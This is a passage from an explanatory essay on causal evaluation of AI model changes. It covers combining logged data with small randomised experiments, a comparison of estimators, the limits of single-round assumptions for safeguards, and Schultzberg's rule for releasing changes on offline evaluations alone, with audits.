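The proof uses the assumptions in turn. Randomisation means that a user's hidden state is unrelated to the model they get. The single-round assumption extends this to the reply, so among users in the same context, those who got a good reply do not differ systematically from those who got a bad one. The scoring rule therefore compares replies fairly, and it still applies after release because outcomes are assumed to be stable. Replay then shows how often each model gives each reply, and the last assumption lets the analyst average over contexts.

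A reader who likes concise prose may choose a terse model and also rate its summaries more favourably. Identical replies from different models can therefore have different average scores in the log, and collecting more data does not fix this. The log can still reduce noise. For example, researchers can use it to make a rough prediction, so that the small experiment only has to estimate the correction.

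Jin and Syrgkanis present the experiment and the simulator as jointly necessary, but the experiment alone would be enough for the models that the theorem covers, because the average outcome among users randomly assigned to a model already estimates its value. The simulator makes the estimates more efficient. With 100 randomised outcomes and 20 models, each model has only about five outcomes of its own, but a shared scoring rule can be fitted to all 100. The same reasoning might extend to a new model whose replies resemble those in the experiment. That would be more useful to a company, but the theorem does not cover models left out of the experiment.

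### Which estimator did best

Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of learning the scoring rule. The first test used news summaries with invented outcomes, so the true values were known. Its 24 settings varied the strength of hidden confounding, the size of the log (2,000 or 20,000 rows) and the size of the experiment (20 or 100). The second test used 48 difficult news articles, real summaries from 20 systems and a language model's scores. Each estimator recommended a system for unseen articles, and its regret was the quality lost by not picking the best one.

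| How the estimator uses the log | Settings won, invented outcomes | Regret above the best method, real summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fits log and experiment together | 12 | 4.8% |
| Uses only the log | 4 | 7.9% |
| Corrects the log's predictions with the experiment | 2 | 7.9% |
| Ignores the log | 5 | 8.8% |
| Corrects the log's predictions with both sources | 1 | 24.0% |
| Uses the log only to learn features of the text | 0 | 77.6% |

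No method performed best in every setting. With synthetic outcomes and a large log, fitting the experimental and logged data together was best in all six settings when the experiment had 20 rows, but using the experiment alone was best in five of six when it had 100. Learning features from the log did worst in the results above, but in a third test, on fixes for software bugs, it was among the best methods when the score depended mainly on a fix's size and focus. It fell behind once the weight on fixing the bug rose above about a quarter.

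Many of these differences are no larger than the noise. The log's size should not affect the estimator that ignores the log, yet with real summaries and 20 randomised outcomes, its regret was 0.0170 in the runs with a small log and 0.0140 in the runs with a large one. The leading methods often differed by less than this gap of 0.0030.

The good result for the log alone is also weak reassurance. The researchers constructed both the log and the experiment by resampling a pool of scored summaries, so they chose how strong the confounding was. On Twitter, users' own behaviour created the confounding, and most log-based estimates had the wrong sign.

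The doubly robust correction often increased the error here, although it is attractive for a banner with logged propensities. For the estimator that ignores the log, it nearly doubled the error in the systems' overall values, from 0.084 to 0.161. Each of the 20 systems had a propensity of 1/20, so every correction had a weight of 20. In an even split between a banner and no banner, the weight would be 2.

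### Why the single-round assumption matters for safeguards

A refusal is one reply to one message, so the single-round assumption is reasonable if the context includes everything the model reads. The assumption fails in longer conversations, because the user's second message depends on their hidden state and the model's second reply depends on that message.

Suppose an analyst treats the whole transcript as M and finds that calm transcripts precede little harm. Some transcripts are calm because the model responded well, and others because the user was never in danger. The scoring rule cannot distinguish these cases, even in a randomised experiment, so a model may score well because its users are resilient. Jin and Syrgkanis state that their framework does not cover repeated interactions, which they leave to future work.

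Conversations also diverge soon after a safeguard changes a reply, so the simulator would need realistic users as well as the right model. A plain comparison of harm between randomly assigned groups avoids both difficulties because it doesn't require scoring transcripts, but it needs more people.

### When an offline evaluation can replace an experiment

A company that tests dozens of changes a year would like to release some based on offline evaluations alone. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), who works at Spotify, says this would require that, across many earlier changes of the same kind, those that improved the offline score also tended to improve the live outcome. Schultzberg calls this trial-level surrogacy, a term from clinical research. It is not enough for the grader to agree with people about individual replies.

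Even if a score explains the whole effect of a change on users in every past experiment, a rise in the score may not indicate whether the next change will help them. This would happen if each change affected users only through the score, but a higher score helped users in half of the experiments and hurt them in the other half.

Schultzberg's rule releases a change, drops it or sends it to a live experiment, depending on the measured offline effect X. If true effects and the offline measurement error follow normal distributions, the live effect given X = x has mean

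$$m(x) = \mu_Y + \frac{\Omega_{SY}}{\Omega_{SS} + \sigma_S^2}\,(x - \mu_S)$$

Here μ_S and μ_Y are the average offline and live effects of past changes, Ω_SS is the variance of the true offline effects, Ω_SY is their covariance with the live effects, and σ_S² is the noise in the new offline measurement. In an invented example about a customer-support agent, an offline gain of 2.94 percentage points predicts a live gain of 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.22, which leaves a 10% chance that the change makes things worse. Releasing every change with an offline effect above 2.94 and dropping every change below −3.02 would settle 20% of changes without an experiment.

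Past experiments are also noisy, which makes the relationship between offline and live effects look weaker than it is. In the same example, true offline effects explain 60% of the variance in live effects, but the figure calculated from the raw estimates would be 24%. Subtracting the known measurement noise corrects this. A grader that treats the two versions differently is a worse problem. If it misses 3 percentage points more of the new version's good replies, a true gain of 2 points becomes an apparent loss of 0.25 points.

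Schultzberg tried the method on 183 headline changes from Upworthy, a news site that tested its headlines on readers. A language model rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the live outcome was clicks. The ratings explained about 2% of the variance in the effect on clicks, even after the correction. To skip a live experiment under the rule, a change would have needed to gain 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every change required one. The weak link is unsurprising because clarity and clicks are different goals, but the rule did prevent reliance on a poor evaluation.

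Safeguards against rare harms would seldom meet the requirement, because 200 past trials, each able to detect a fall from 10 to 5 per 100,000 conversations, would take about 188 million conversations. The rule also limits the chance that a change makes things worse but not how much worse, which matters when the outcome is self-harm.

A company that uses such a rule does not measure live outcomes for the changes it releases without a test. If developers learn to raise the offline score without helping users, the remaining experiments may not reveal it. Schultzberg proposes auditing a random share of these untested releases with live experiments. In a simulation where large offline gains stopped helping users, 31% of released changes were harmful or useless, against a promised limit of 10%. Monitoring only the ordinary experiments detected the problem in 1.7% of runs, while auditing 40% of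 releases detected it in 96%, typically after three or four rounds of about 150 proposed changes each. Each audit of a crisis banner would withhold an apparently better version from some users, so it would need the same ethical justification as any other trial.
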